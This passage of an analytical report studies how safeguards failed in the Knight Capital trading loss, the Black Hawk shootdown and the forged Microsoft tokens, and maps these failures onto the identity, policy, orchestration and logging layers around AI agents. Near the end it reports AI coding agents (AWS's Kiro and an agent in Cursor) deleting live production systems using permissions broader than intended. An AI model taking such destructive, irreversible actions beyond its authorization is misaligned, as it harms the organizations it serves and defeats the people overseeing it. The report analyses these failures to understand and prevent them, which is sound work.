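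This evidence also counts against tight coupling as the main explanation. Seven minutes is short, but the pilots set the pace. The rules allowed them time to ask questions and make a second pass, and they did not use it.

Individual error explains the decision to fire better than it explains the failure of every other protection. More careful pilots might well have saved the helicopters, but they would still have had no flight times, no common radio channel and no warning from the AWACS. People in several units also overlooked the same aircraft, as one would expect if no unit thought that keeping track of them was its job. Commanders seem to have recognized this. Within a day they began adding helicopter flight times to the daily orders, defining the AWACS crew's duties more precisely and tightening the rules of engagement.

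Leveson's model also has a weakness, because it can accommodate almost any fact. An official who took part in the Air Force's inquiries said there were more than 130 separate mistakes. A model that includes them all is useful for finding things to repair, but it does not show which mistakes mattered most. The effect of even the clearest violation is hard to judge. GAO found it difficult to predict whether a direct call to the command officer would have changed the outcome, since he was already listening.

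### Who was held responsible

Two Air Force commands investigated seven officers each. One took new testimony about the AWACS crew and related officers. The other relied on the accident board's interviews to examine the pilots and the operation's leaders. Only the AWACS senior director, Captain Jim Wang, faced a court-martial, which acquitted him of dereliction of duty. The Air Force charged the wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty but dropped the charges. Ten officers, including both pilots, received letters ranging from counseling to reprimand, and three faced no action. In August 1995, days after a congressional hearing, the Air Force chief of staff disqualified the pilots from flying for three years and acted to keep three AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least as long.

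Divided control made it hard to hold anyone responsible, because each officer could point to someone else's duty. The officer who led the AWACS inquiry advised against homicide charges, reasoning that the crew could not have foreseen the pilots' misidentification. The officer who heard the wingman's case concluded that the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered, which relieved the wingman of the duty to identify the target independently. Wang argued that his screen had not shown the helicopters as friendly. The Defense Department did not let GAO interview the officials who decided these cases, so GAO could not confirm that they had acted without improper pressure from superiors.

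### Comparison with the four layers around an AI agent

The identification codes correspond to the identity layer, the rules of engagement to the policy layer, the AWACS controllers' direction of flights to the orchestration layer, and the recordings to the logging layer. The comparison has limits. A missing credential usually stops an agent from acting, whereas a missing reply exposed the helicopters to attack. The AWACS crew advised pilots who could look and judge for themselves, while orchestration software starts and stops an agent's work directly. The recordings helped only afterwards, when investigators learned from the AWACS tapes that friendly signals had been arriving while the F-15s reportedly received none. The lead pilot had forgotten to switch on his cockpit recorder. A logging layer can help while the agent is still running if it alerts someone with the authority to act.

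## Knight Capital, 2012: automated trading without time to intervene

On the morning of August 1, 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital sent the stock market millions of orders that no customer had placed. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop them and lost more than $460 million. The case is a better test of tight coupling as an explanation than the Black Hawk shootdown because software, rather than people, set the pace of events.

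### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001), three of the four failures there had happened before, the fourth was in a new safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one alone. Together the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water, as they had been trained to do.

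Perrow sorts systems by how their parts interact and how tightly the parts are coupled. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, people can trace a failure's effects from one step to the next. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see. The parts may be close together, share a connection, or feed back into one another, and operators may have only indirect readings of them. One example is a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another.

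Coupling concerns slack. In a tightly coupled system the steps cannot wait or change order, only one method reaches the goal, and spare capacity exists only where designers put it. In a loosely coupled system, people can delay a step or improvise a substitute. A university can find another teacher for a course, but nobody can find another wall for a dam. Perrow's chart combines the two dimensions:

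| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

Complex, tightly coupled systems are prone to what Perrow calls normal accidents, or system accidents. By "normal" he means inevitable, not frequent. No part of any system is perfect, so small failures keep occurring. Sooner or later a few combine in a way that no designer foresaw, so there is no safeguard for the combination and the operators do not understand it. Because the system is tightly coupled, the damage spreads before they can work out what is happening. More safeguards may not help, because each one adds another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow therefore wanted to change the systems themselves by making them more linear, more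 loosely coupled or smaller. He thought society should give up a technology if the possible catastrophe was too great.

The theory also poses a dilemma for managers, because a system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs decentralized and centralized control at once. When a system is complex, operators need to use their own judgment, because only those closest to the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small failures. But tight coupling requires central control, because events move too fast for discussion and only the top of the organization sees the whole system. Perrow saw no clear solution short of a massive and inefficient redesign, and found that risky systems usually erred toward centralization because designers and managers preferred it.

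### The missed server

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The trouble arose in SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. SMARS received a "parent" order and split it into smaller "child" orders based on the shares available. Power Peg, an old routine in the program, used a counter to stop once the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer detect when the parent order was full. This did no harm for seven years because nothing activated the routine.

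In the summer of 2012, Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on August 1. The code was supposed to replace an old routine called Power Peg, but it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the code on July 27, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag would now activate the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

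At 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled." A group of Knight employees received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Orders for early trading triggered the emails, and different orders later caused the losses, but both problems came from the same missed server. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived.

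When trading opened, the eighth server began filling customers' orders and did not stop. From 212 parent orders, SMARS produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 trades a second. In 37 of those stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10 percent. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In the other 74, it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, having sold shares it did not own.

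Senior staff saw positions building up at the opening, and the technology team searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which would have been sensible if the update had been faulty. But the update was the only thing keeping Power Peg inactive on those servers, and without it they began running Power Peg too, as the eighth server already was.

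### Controls that did not connect

The missed server was a component fault. Whoever ran SMARS could have found it with a checklist and fixed it by copying some files. It became a disaster because Knight's other controls had no effect on the orders the router sent.

The flag was the seam between deployment and routing. Reusing it was safe only if the new code reached every server, so the programmers' decision depended on a technician's work that nobody verified. Another seam lay between the router and the systems that fed it. Knight checked for erroneous orders before they reached SMARS, but the 212 parent orders were genuine, so those checks found no errors. Part of the order-handling system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass that information to SMARS. Nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. Knight's checks applied only before orders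 were split, whereas the refund limit in the earlier retailer example applied only to the pieces of a claim after the software had split it.

Knight's risk limits could not stop the router either. Trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order went into a holding account, the 33 Account, which had a limit of $2 million. The unwanted positions came to more than 3,000 times that amount. But Knight had not linked the account to any control that could block orders, so enforcing the limit depended on someone checking the account against it. Knight knew how to build such a link, since certain strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically when they reached their profit-and-loss limits.

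People watching PMON, Knight's main risk monitor, had to make that comparison themselves. PMON showed positions only after the trades had happened. It raised no alerts and did not display the limits, so viewers had to remember them, and its figures were delayed during heavy trading. The 33 Account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

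The SEC's order does not name the owner of every control, so some of these gaps may have been within a single team. According to the order, the firm's 2011 assessment missed them because compliance, business and technology staff largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. That October, an error involving another system cost Knight nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk continued to use data from a weekend test as the market opened on Monday. The firm corrected that desk's procedures but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

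The speed of trading explains the size of Knight's loss better than it explains the failure to stop it. Knight had 89 minutes between the first email and the market opening, then another 45 in which someone could have disconnected SMARS. The Black Hawk shootdown took seven minutes. Knight's staff could not diagnose the problem while every minute added almost 90,000 trades. They also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so they kept looking for a repair. The gaps between the controls prolonged the confusion, and tight coupling made each minute of it expensive.

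### The Market Access Rule

Knight had also broken a rule that might have prevented the loss. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and all of it applied by the end of November 2011. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection. The *Code of Federal Regulations* (2011) sets out the controls that such a broker must have. They must be reasonably designed to:

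- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- reject orders that look like duplicates or whose price or size is out of bounds, whether singly or over a short period;
- block orders that do not meet legal requirements, and keep unauthorized people off the trading systems;
- send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades.

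These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control." In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the SEC's staff explained that the broker must be able to monitor the controls directly and that only the broker may adjust them during the day. The broker may use software from an exchange or another independent supplier, but it must investigate whether the software works instead of relying only on the supplier's assurances. The broker may not hand control to a sister company.

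The rule makes one exception. If another broker trades through the connection for its own customers and knows them better, the first broker can assign it specific legal checks by written contract, but not the financial limits. The first broker remains responsible for the result.

At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place.

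This arrangement addresses seams between companies by making one firm answer for every control, but it does less about seams inside that firm. Knight had exclusive control over its router, limits and monitor but had not connected them. In 2014, the SEC's staff addressed a related problem, saying that a broker with separate control systems for different exchanges would have to coordinate them.

Certification did not expose the gaps in Knight's controls. In March 2012 its chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements for the chief executive, and all of them believed that Knight was in compliance. Like the officials at Challenger's Level I review, the chief executive could learn only what the people below had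 thought to examine. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, recommends basing the certificate on periodic tests of the controls, which are more likely than an inventory to reveal that a limit is not connected to anything.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC's press release (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. One violation is little evidence of how well the rule works for brokers that follow it. But the rule's central requirement partly resolves Perrow's dilemma. People who understand the business decide in advance how much the firm can afford to risk, and software enforces the limit at trading speed without anyone having to work out what has gone wrong. A firm-wide capital limit linked to SMARS would have stopped the orders at some point, even if everyone at Knight had remained confused.

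### OpenAI's outage in December 2024

Monitoring can itself be one of the interacting parts. On December 11, 2024, a new monitoring service took down ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products for more than four hours. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) traces the outage to this service, which was meant to improve reliability by collecting detailed measurements from the company's computer clusters. The service made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive queries to the control plane, the software that manages the cluster, and each query took more work as the cluster grew. No problem had appeared in a test on a smaller cluster, but in the largest clusters, thousands of machines sent the queries at once and overwhelmed the control plane.

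The programs that served users should have been able to run without the control plane for a while, but they found one another through a directory that depended on it. Stored copies of directory entries hid the damage for up to 20 minutes while the rollout continued. Engineers received an alert at 3:13 p.m. and had identified the cause by 3:16, but the system did not fully recover until 7:38. They needed the control plane to remove the monitoring service, and the overload had locked them out of it.

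The outage fits Perrow's theory more closely than Knight's failure does. As the software blog Surfing Complexity pointed out in *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024), software can pass every functional test and still overload a system at full scale. OpenAI's staff, unlike Knight's, understood the fault almost at once. They presumably had the authority to stop the service but lacked the technical means. OpenAI said it would build an emergency route to the control plane and make the programs that serve users less dependent on the control plane, which would loosen the coupling. An ordinary oversight also contributed, since the company had checked the new service's processing and memory use but not the load it would put on the control plane.

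### Whether the theory explains too much

Perrow's theory is hard to refute, and Silvast and Kelman (2013) give two reasons in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* A long safe record is not evidence against the theory, because the accident it predicts may still happen. Whether an event counts as a system accident also depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. At Knight, an analyst who looks only at SMARS finds one server with the wrong code, while one who includes the risk limits, the emails and the repair finds several failures that interacted. Silvast and Kelman still want engineers to learn the theory because, they argue, society keeps building as if it were false.

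Perrow's chart has a similar weakness. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) observe that its placement of systems does not match their accident records. No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash, though Perrow rates both systems as complex and tightly coupled. The chart rates mining as less prone to accidents, but mining has a long history of them. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred some systems' positions from how often they failed, which would make the argument circular.

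Perrow defends the theory by arguing that catastrophes are rare even in dangerous systems because they need many conditions to coincide. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. The wind, the nearby population and the lack of warning didn't combine in any of them as they had at Bhopal. Perrow also cites a study of petrochemical plants by Wolf and Berniker that supported the theory. This study is a better answer than the count of near-disasters because it measured complexity and coupling directly. The count explains why safe years are weak evidence, but it doesn't show that complexity and coupling caused the leaks.

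Leveson and colleagues keep the two concepts but apply them to particular designs instead of whole industries. Engineers choose much of a system's coupling, so two nuclear plants can differ in how tightly coupled they are. This version is easier to test and more useful for understanding Knight, where nothing inherent to electronic trading explains why one trading group had an automatic shutdown and SMARS did not.

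In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that management failures, especially in passing on information, readily explain even Perrow's model case. There is good evidence for this. Before a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the same failure had occurred nine times at plants with reactors from the same manufacturer, which had not told its customers. One of the manufacturer's senior engineers had called for clearer instructions to operators 13 months before the accident, but the warning got lost inside the company. That looks more like structural secrecy than an unforeseeable combination of failures. Hopkins adds that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line operators, and that an explanation based on management does this just as well.

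In *The limits of normal accident theory*, Hopkins concludes that the theory covers very few accidents and has little to offer policymakers. Perrow accepts much of the first point. He regarded component failures as far more common than system accidents, and classed Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl as avoidable mistakes. He also thought that the company running Three Mile Island had not tried very hard to prevent accidents. But he claimed that greater effort would only have postponed such an accident, not ruled it out, and evidence of poor management at one plant cannot settle whether he was right.

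Hopkins's approach fits Knight better. In Perrow's pure case of a system accident, nobody does anything seriously wrong, whereas the SEC listed several simple precautions that Knight had neglected. A second technician could have spotted the missed server. Someone assigned to read the emails could have found the fault before the market opened, and a retest in 2005 could have revealed the broken counter. These remedies are easier to see in hindsight, and Perrow warned that investigators seldom examine organizations that had the same weaknesses but no accident. But Knight could have seen beforehand that new code should be double-checked on a system that trades billions of dollars of shares. Perrow's account still fits the way four harmless conditions (dead code, a moved counter, a reused flag and a missed server) combined, and the way a reasonable repair made the result worse.

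### High reliability organizations

Other researchers doubted that complex, tightly coupled systems had to fail. In the mid-1980s, a group at Berkeley began studying three organizations that did dangerous work with very few accidents: US Navy aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) considered carrier flight operations the most extreme activity they studied.

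A carrier has a steep hierarchy on paper, but Rochlin and colleagues were surprised by how flexibly its crew worked in practice. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts describes how decisions in all three organizations follow rank in routine work but move in an emergency to whoever knows most, regardless of rank. Senior managers watch and step in only when something is about to go wrong. Crews train continuously, use several channels for important messages and check each other's work. If this is right, it answers Perrow's dilemma, because an organization can be centralized at one moment and decentralized the next.

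The safety record is encouraging but hard to interpret. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Those figures cover all naval aircraft, not just those on carriers, and do not separate the effects of organization and better equipment, such as the angled flight deck.

Perrow and his allies reply with cases from the same kind of system. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces and, by Perrow's account, found high reliability theory inadequate. But Leveson and colleagues note that the near misses could be evidence either that the forces were lucky or that their defenses worked well.

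Leveson and colleagues raise the stronger objection that the organizations used as models were not tightly coupled in the first place. Air traffic control keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake, and carriers in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. Both also used stable, well-understood technology and could put safety first, while most companies must change their products and compete. Roberts concedes that much of the research starts from organizations already thought reliable, which makes it hard to tell whether their practices caused their success. She also says researchers have paid too little attention to the links between organizations, so their findings are weakest at seams between companies.

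One practice that may still carry over is letting even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues point out that this authority only allows a move to a state that is almost always safe when there is little other traffic. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Knight's situation was closer to the carrier's. Disconnecting SMARS would have left some customers' orders unfilled, but it could not have added to the unwanted positions, as removing the new code did.

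## The theft of US government email from Microsoft, 2023: each team assumed another had checked

In May and June 2023, hackers broke into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and a member of Congress. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558, and investigators link it to the Chinese government. No AI agent took part, but the case is relevant to agents because the hackers forged tokens, the credentials that an agent's identity layer also depends on.

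The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) examines how Microsoft was organized as well as what was wrong with its code. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel of officials and private-sector security experts, interviewed 20 organizations for it, including Microsoft, several victims, and competitors such as Google and Amazon. Microsoft cooperated fully, but much of the review's account of events inside the company rests on Microsoft's own statements.

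### Tokens and signing keys

When someone signs in to a cloud service, an identity system checks the password and issues a token, a short piece of data that identifies the user and lists what they may open. The browser sends the token to the mail server with each request, so the user does not have to enter the password again.

The server needs proof that the token came from the identity system, so the identity system uses a signing key, a long secret number, to compute a digital signature from the token's contents. The server checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but cannot create them. If anyone alters the token, the check fails.

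This protects against tampering but not against theft of the signing key. A thief who has the key can write a token with a valid signature for any user the key covers. The thief never has to sign in, so passwords and extra checks such as a code sent to a phone do not help. Microsoft's tokens were also bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them.

AI agents now use the same technology. In April 2026 Microsoft released a service that gives agents their own identities in Entra, its identity system for businesses and governments. According to the release note *General Availability* (2026), the service uses OAuth 2.0, a standard protocol for issuing access tokens. Anyone who could forge an agent's token would have all of that agent's access.

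### How a consumer key opened government mailboxes

Microsoft ran one identity system, more than 20 years old, for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, and a newer one, Entra, for organizations. Each had its own signing keys, and a consumer key should never have opened an organization's mailbox.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the failure to a change in September 2018. Customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account, so Microsoft began publishing the public keys of both systems at a single web address, or endpoint. An application that used this endpoint had to check that one of the listed keys matched the signature, and then that the key belonged to the right identity system for the account. Microsoft documented the second check. It also supplied a library of ready-made code to help developers validate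 tokens. The library made the first check, but Microsoft did not update it to make the second.

In 2022 Microsoft's mail system switched to the shared endpoint. Its developers "incorrectly assumed" that the library performed complete validation, so they did not add the second check. From then on, the mail system would accept a token with a consumer signature as proof of identity for a government mailbox.

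Both sides had reasons for what they did. The library verified signatures correctly, and its documentation described what developers still had to do. The mail developers relied on the company's own code for a delicate task, which is usually safer than writing new code. This resembles the boundary failure in the Black Hawk case, because either side could have made the check and each left it to the other.

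The Board noted that the stolen key could also have given the attackers access to applications other than email, inside and outside Microsoft, if their code failed to validate tokens properly. Microsoft was confident, based on its logs, that the attackers had used the key only for email.

### Why a key from 2016 still worked

Companies regularly replace signing keys, a practice called rotation, so that a stolen key soon becomes useless. Microsoft had automated rotation in its enterprise system but, by 2023, had not carried out its plan to do the same for consumer accounts. Staff had been replacing the consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. A major cloud outage in 2021, which Microsoft linked to the manual process, led the company to stop rotating consumer keys altogether.

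The key that Storm-0558 obtained dated from 2016. Microsoft had intended to retire it in March 2021 but ran into difficulties while strengthening the consumer key systems. The responsible teams received no automatic alert that an old key was still active.

Pausing a procedure that had just caused an outage protected the service, but it also left no process for retiring old keys. A year later, the mail update made those keys far more dangerous, because a consumer key could now open enterprise accounts. The dead code on Knight Capital's servers also became much more harmful after a later change elsewhere.

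### How the State Department noticed

On June 15, 2023, the State Department's security operations center saw unusual access to its mail systems. The next day a custom alert named "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times. The alert used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records when someone opens items in a mailbox and with which application. State's analysts had worked out which applications normally read the department's mail, and the alert flagged an application that was not among them. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

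State could see this log only because it had bought Microsoft's G5 license, which included a premium logging service. Few, if any, of the other victims had this license. CISA's *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), a joint advisory with the FBI, reported that the two agencies knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion. Detecting the intrusion also required analyzing the log. The Board heard that few organizations analyzed this large log in detail, whereas State had three years of experience in tracking suspicious access to mailboxes.

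Customers without the license also struggled to investigate. On June 23, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was a victim and switched on the premium logging, but it had never collected those logs for earlier activity. Its first reports dated the theft of Commerce's data to June 21, but audit logs it supplied later showed access from June 6. In Britain, where the victims also lacked the premium log, the National Cyber Security Centre had trouble verifying what Microsoft said about earlier activity. SecurityWeek reported intense criticism of Microsoft's extra charge for these logs.

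Microsoft's own monitoring missed the forged tokens even though the identity system had not issued them, the key that signed them was two years past its planned retirement, and it was a consumer key being used to access enterprise accounts. The mail system did not compare incoming tokens with a record of those Microsoft had issued, and Microsoft had no alert for tokens that did not match how its own software generated them.

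After State's report, Microsoft first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices. British investigators, acting on Microsoft's initial advice, spent two days collecting victims' devices. Microsoft did not discover until June 26, ten days after State's call, that someone was signing tokens with Microsoft's own key. By July 3 it had revoked the key and corrected the validation code. Because Microsoft's identity system no longer used the revoked key, investigators knew that any new token signed with it was forged.

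One organization could therefore see the intrusion, while another had the authority to stop it. State had the evidence but could not revoke a Microsoft key. According to CISA's advisory to customers, all the measures needed to stop this activity were Microsoft's responsibility. Microsoft could revoke the key at any time but did not know that anyone was misusing it.

Warnings to individual victims had a similar problem. Microsoft knew whose accounts the attackers had entered, but some people took its messages for spam. Congressman Don Bacon distrusted an email that asked him to change his password, so he changed it without using the link. He learned of the break-in only when the FBI contacted him a month later. The FBI eventually decided to notify every account owner it had identified. Legal restrictions at first kept Microsoft from giving government agencies the names of employees whose personal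 accounts had been breached, which delayed the agencies' help.

### Microsoft's changing account of the stolen key

Microsoft has not established how the attackers got the key. In July 2023 it said it was still investigating. It also described the key as inactive, and TechTarget's *Microsoft still investigating stolen MSA key from email attacks* pointed out that this did not explain how anyone could still use it. The Board later explained that Microsoft had meant to retire the key but had never removed it.

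On September 6, 2023, Microsoft announced that it had concluded its technical investigation and explained how it thought the key had been stolen. It said the consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, known as a crash dump. A software fault had let the key into the snapshot, and the system meant to detect it there had failed. Staff had then moved the snapshot from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where a second scan also missed the key. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft called this sequence the "most probable mechanism" but said it no longer had logs that could show the theft.

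Soon afterwards Microsoft realized that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November but left the public statement unchanged, and once told the Board that the errors were "not material." Microsoft corrected the statement on March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. It still thought the key had most likely leaked through operational mistakes and that the attackers had reached it through an engineer's account. In April 2025 it was still describing methods it "suspect[ed]" the attackers had used.

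If the September account were true, it would be another seam failure, because the people who moved the snapshot assumed earlier controls had removed the key. But without the snapshot or the logs, the account remains a hypothesis. The evidence for a 2021 break-in is better. Microsoft told the Board that Storm-0558 had compromised the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft bought in 2020. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials without detecting the compromise. Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting this break-in to the stolen key.

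### The Board's findings and recommendations

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It cited the decision to stop rotating keys, the failure to detect the forgery, the compromised device and the delay in correcting the public account. The Board thought any one of these failings might have been understandable, but together they showed that the company had given too little priority to security investment and risk management. It also mentioned a separate break-in by Russian hackers, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024.

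The report makes 25 recommendations. It asked Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reforms with specific deadlines, and to consider putting new features second until security had improved substantially. Several recommendations to all cloud providers match particular weaknesses in this case:

| Weakness at Microsoft | Recommended practice |
|---|---|
| The mail system accepted tokens that Microsoft had not issued | Record each token when issuing it, and check that record before granting access |
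| A key from 2016 remained valid | Replace keys automatically and often, for example monthly |
| One key covered all consumer accounts and, because of the flaw, enterprise accounts | Use separate keys for each customer |
| Different services used different code to check tokens | Use the same authentication libraries everywhere |
| Microsoft could not determine how the key had left its systems | Log all access to keys, and keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires |
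| Customers needed a premium license for the log that revealed the intrusion | Give customers logs of access to their data free of charge, and keep them for at least six months |

The Board said at least one major cloud provider already used each of the technical practices it recommended for identity systems. Google, for instance, redesigned its identity system after a 2009 attack that its analysts connect to Storm-0558. It now records most credentials when it issues them and rotates keys automatically where possible. But an outside service that relies on a provider's identity system cannot check the provider's record of issued tokens. By the time the Board reported, Microsoft had stopped reserving detailed security logs for customers who paid extra.

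### A seam failure, a coding error or underinvestment

In July 2023 Microsoft blamed a "validation error in Microsoft code," according to TechTarget. This largely explains the mail flaw. The documentation described the missing check, so the mail team could have learned of it on its own. The team could also have sent its server a test token with a consumer signature, seen the server accept it, and added the check. By that standard the flaw was a component fault. Structural secrecy is a poor explanation, since Microsoft had published the information the developers needed.

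The mail developers wrongly assumed that a library they had not written made both checks. Microsoft changed the library to do so, so developers of other applications no longer had to know that the second check was their job. Correcting only the mail system would have left the next team liable to make the same mistake. The coding error also explains only part of the harm. Without it, the attackers could not have used the key to enter State's or Commerce's official accounts, but they could still have read consumer email.

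The Board put more weight on underinvestment. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024), a Board member, named the decisions that deprioritized enterprise security as a root cause. Underinvestment explains the old key better than a seam does, because the enterprise system already had automatic rotation and the consumer system needed the time and money to adopt it. The comparison with other providers strengthens this explanation by showing that large companies could afford such controls and had reason to build them before 2023. But the comparison is limited because the competitors described their own practices, and the Board made it already knowing which controls Microsoft had lacked.

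Underinvestment explains the mail flaw less well. Microsoft had paid for a shared endpoint, documentation and a validation library, and the mail developers used the library. More testing might have exposed the gap, but this explanation is hard to refute because almost any failure looks preventable with more spending. It is also little help in deciding where to spend. Microsoft could have paid for better separate reviews of the library and the mail system without anyone testing whether the two together rejected the wrong key.

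The paid logs fit both explanations. The Board saw charging for them as a commercial decision that put revenue ahead of security. The charge also meant that detecting a stolen Microsoft key depended on which license a customer had bought, and customers had little reason to expect that their purchase would serve as a check on Microsoft's identity system. Speed, the main factor in tight coupling, mattered little. The attackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, which was ample time for anyone looking for the right signs to find them.

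### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft announced a company-wide security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023. By April 2025, when Microsoft published the progress report *Securing our future*, the program had used the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. The company had moved its token-signing keys into protected hardware and automated their rotation. It had also assigned 14 deputy security chiefs to list and rank risks across the company so that its leaders would have a shared view of them.

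Microsoft has also narrowed the seam that led to the mail flaw. By April 2025, a single standard library validated 90 percent of the Entra tokens for Microsoft's own applications. The company reported that by November the share had passed 94 percent and 72 percent of its services used a common format for security logs. It had begun to check critical tokens against stored records and to limit what many of its keys could sign.

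Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) counts three objectives as fully met, three as nearly complete and twelve as well advanced. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), published that month, describes a system of AI agents that examines a cloud service's source code, identity settings, network and running state together to find weaknesses that a review of any single layer would miss. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90 percent of its findings. This is closer to a test of seams than Knight's inventory of separate controls was.

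Critics doubt that the company went as far as the Board wanted. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* objects that Microsoft kept developing its main products, which it had stopped doing during a security campaign two decades earlier. The progress figures measure how widely Microsoft has adopted its controls, not how many weaknesses remain.

In 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found another flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens, this time in an older service. Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* explains that the flaw could have given an attacker full control of almost any organization's Entra system. Such an attack would have left no trace, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft fixed the flaw after Mollema reported it. Even a 94 percent adoption rate offers limited reassurance against such flaws, because an attacker needs only one service that misses the right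 check.

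## Coding agents that deleted production systems, 2025 and 2026

Two AI coding agents deleted live systems in December 2025 and April 2026. Unlike the hackers who read US government email using forged credentials, the agents used genuine ones, which allowed more than people at the companies involved had realized. One agent was Kiro, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells to programmers and also uses itself. The other ran in Cursor, a coding tool, and deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses.

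### Kiro, December 2025

The Financial Times reported the Kiro incident in February 2026. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December. Engineers had let Kiro change a system that AWS customers use, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment."

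In a published rebuttal, Amazon acknowledged a disruption but said that it affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. It called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted, so the 13-hour figure depends on the newspaper's anonymous sources.

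Employees also told the Financial Times about a second outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that this event affected AWS "entirely false." A spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the company did not deny that it occurred.

Amazon said in a statement quoted by The Stack that the engineer in the December case was using a role "with broader permissions than expected." Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. They also said that the engineers in both incidents had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally required.

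By default, Kiro asks its user for approval before it takes any action, but users can configure what it may do. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention." The public accounts do not establish whether the engineer had switched the prompts off or approved the deletion. Either way, Kiro's prompt goes to the person who started the work, while the usual AWS rule involves a second person.

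### PocketOS, April 2026

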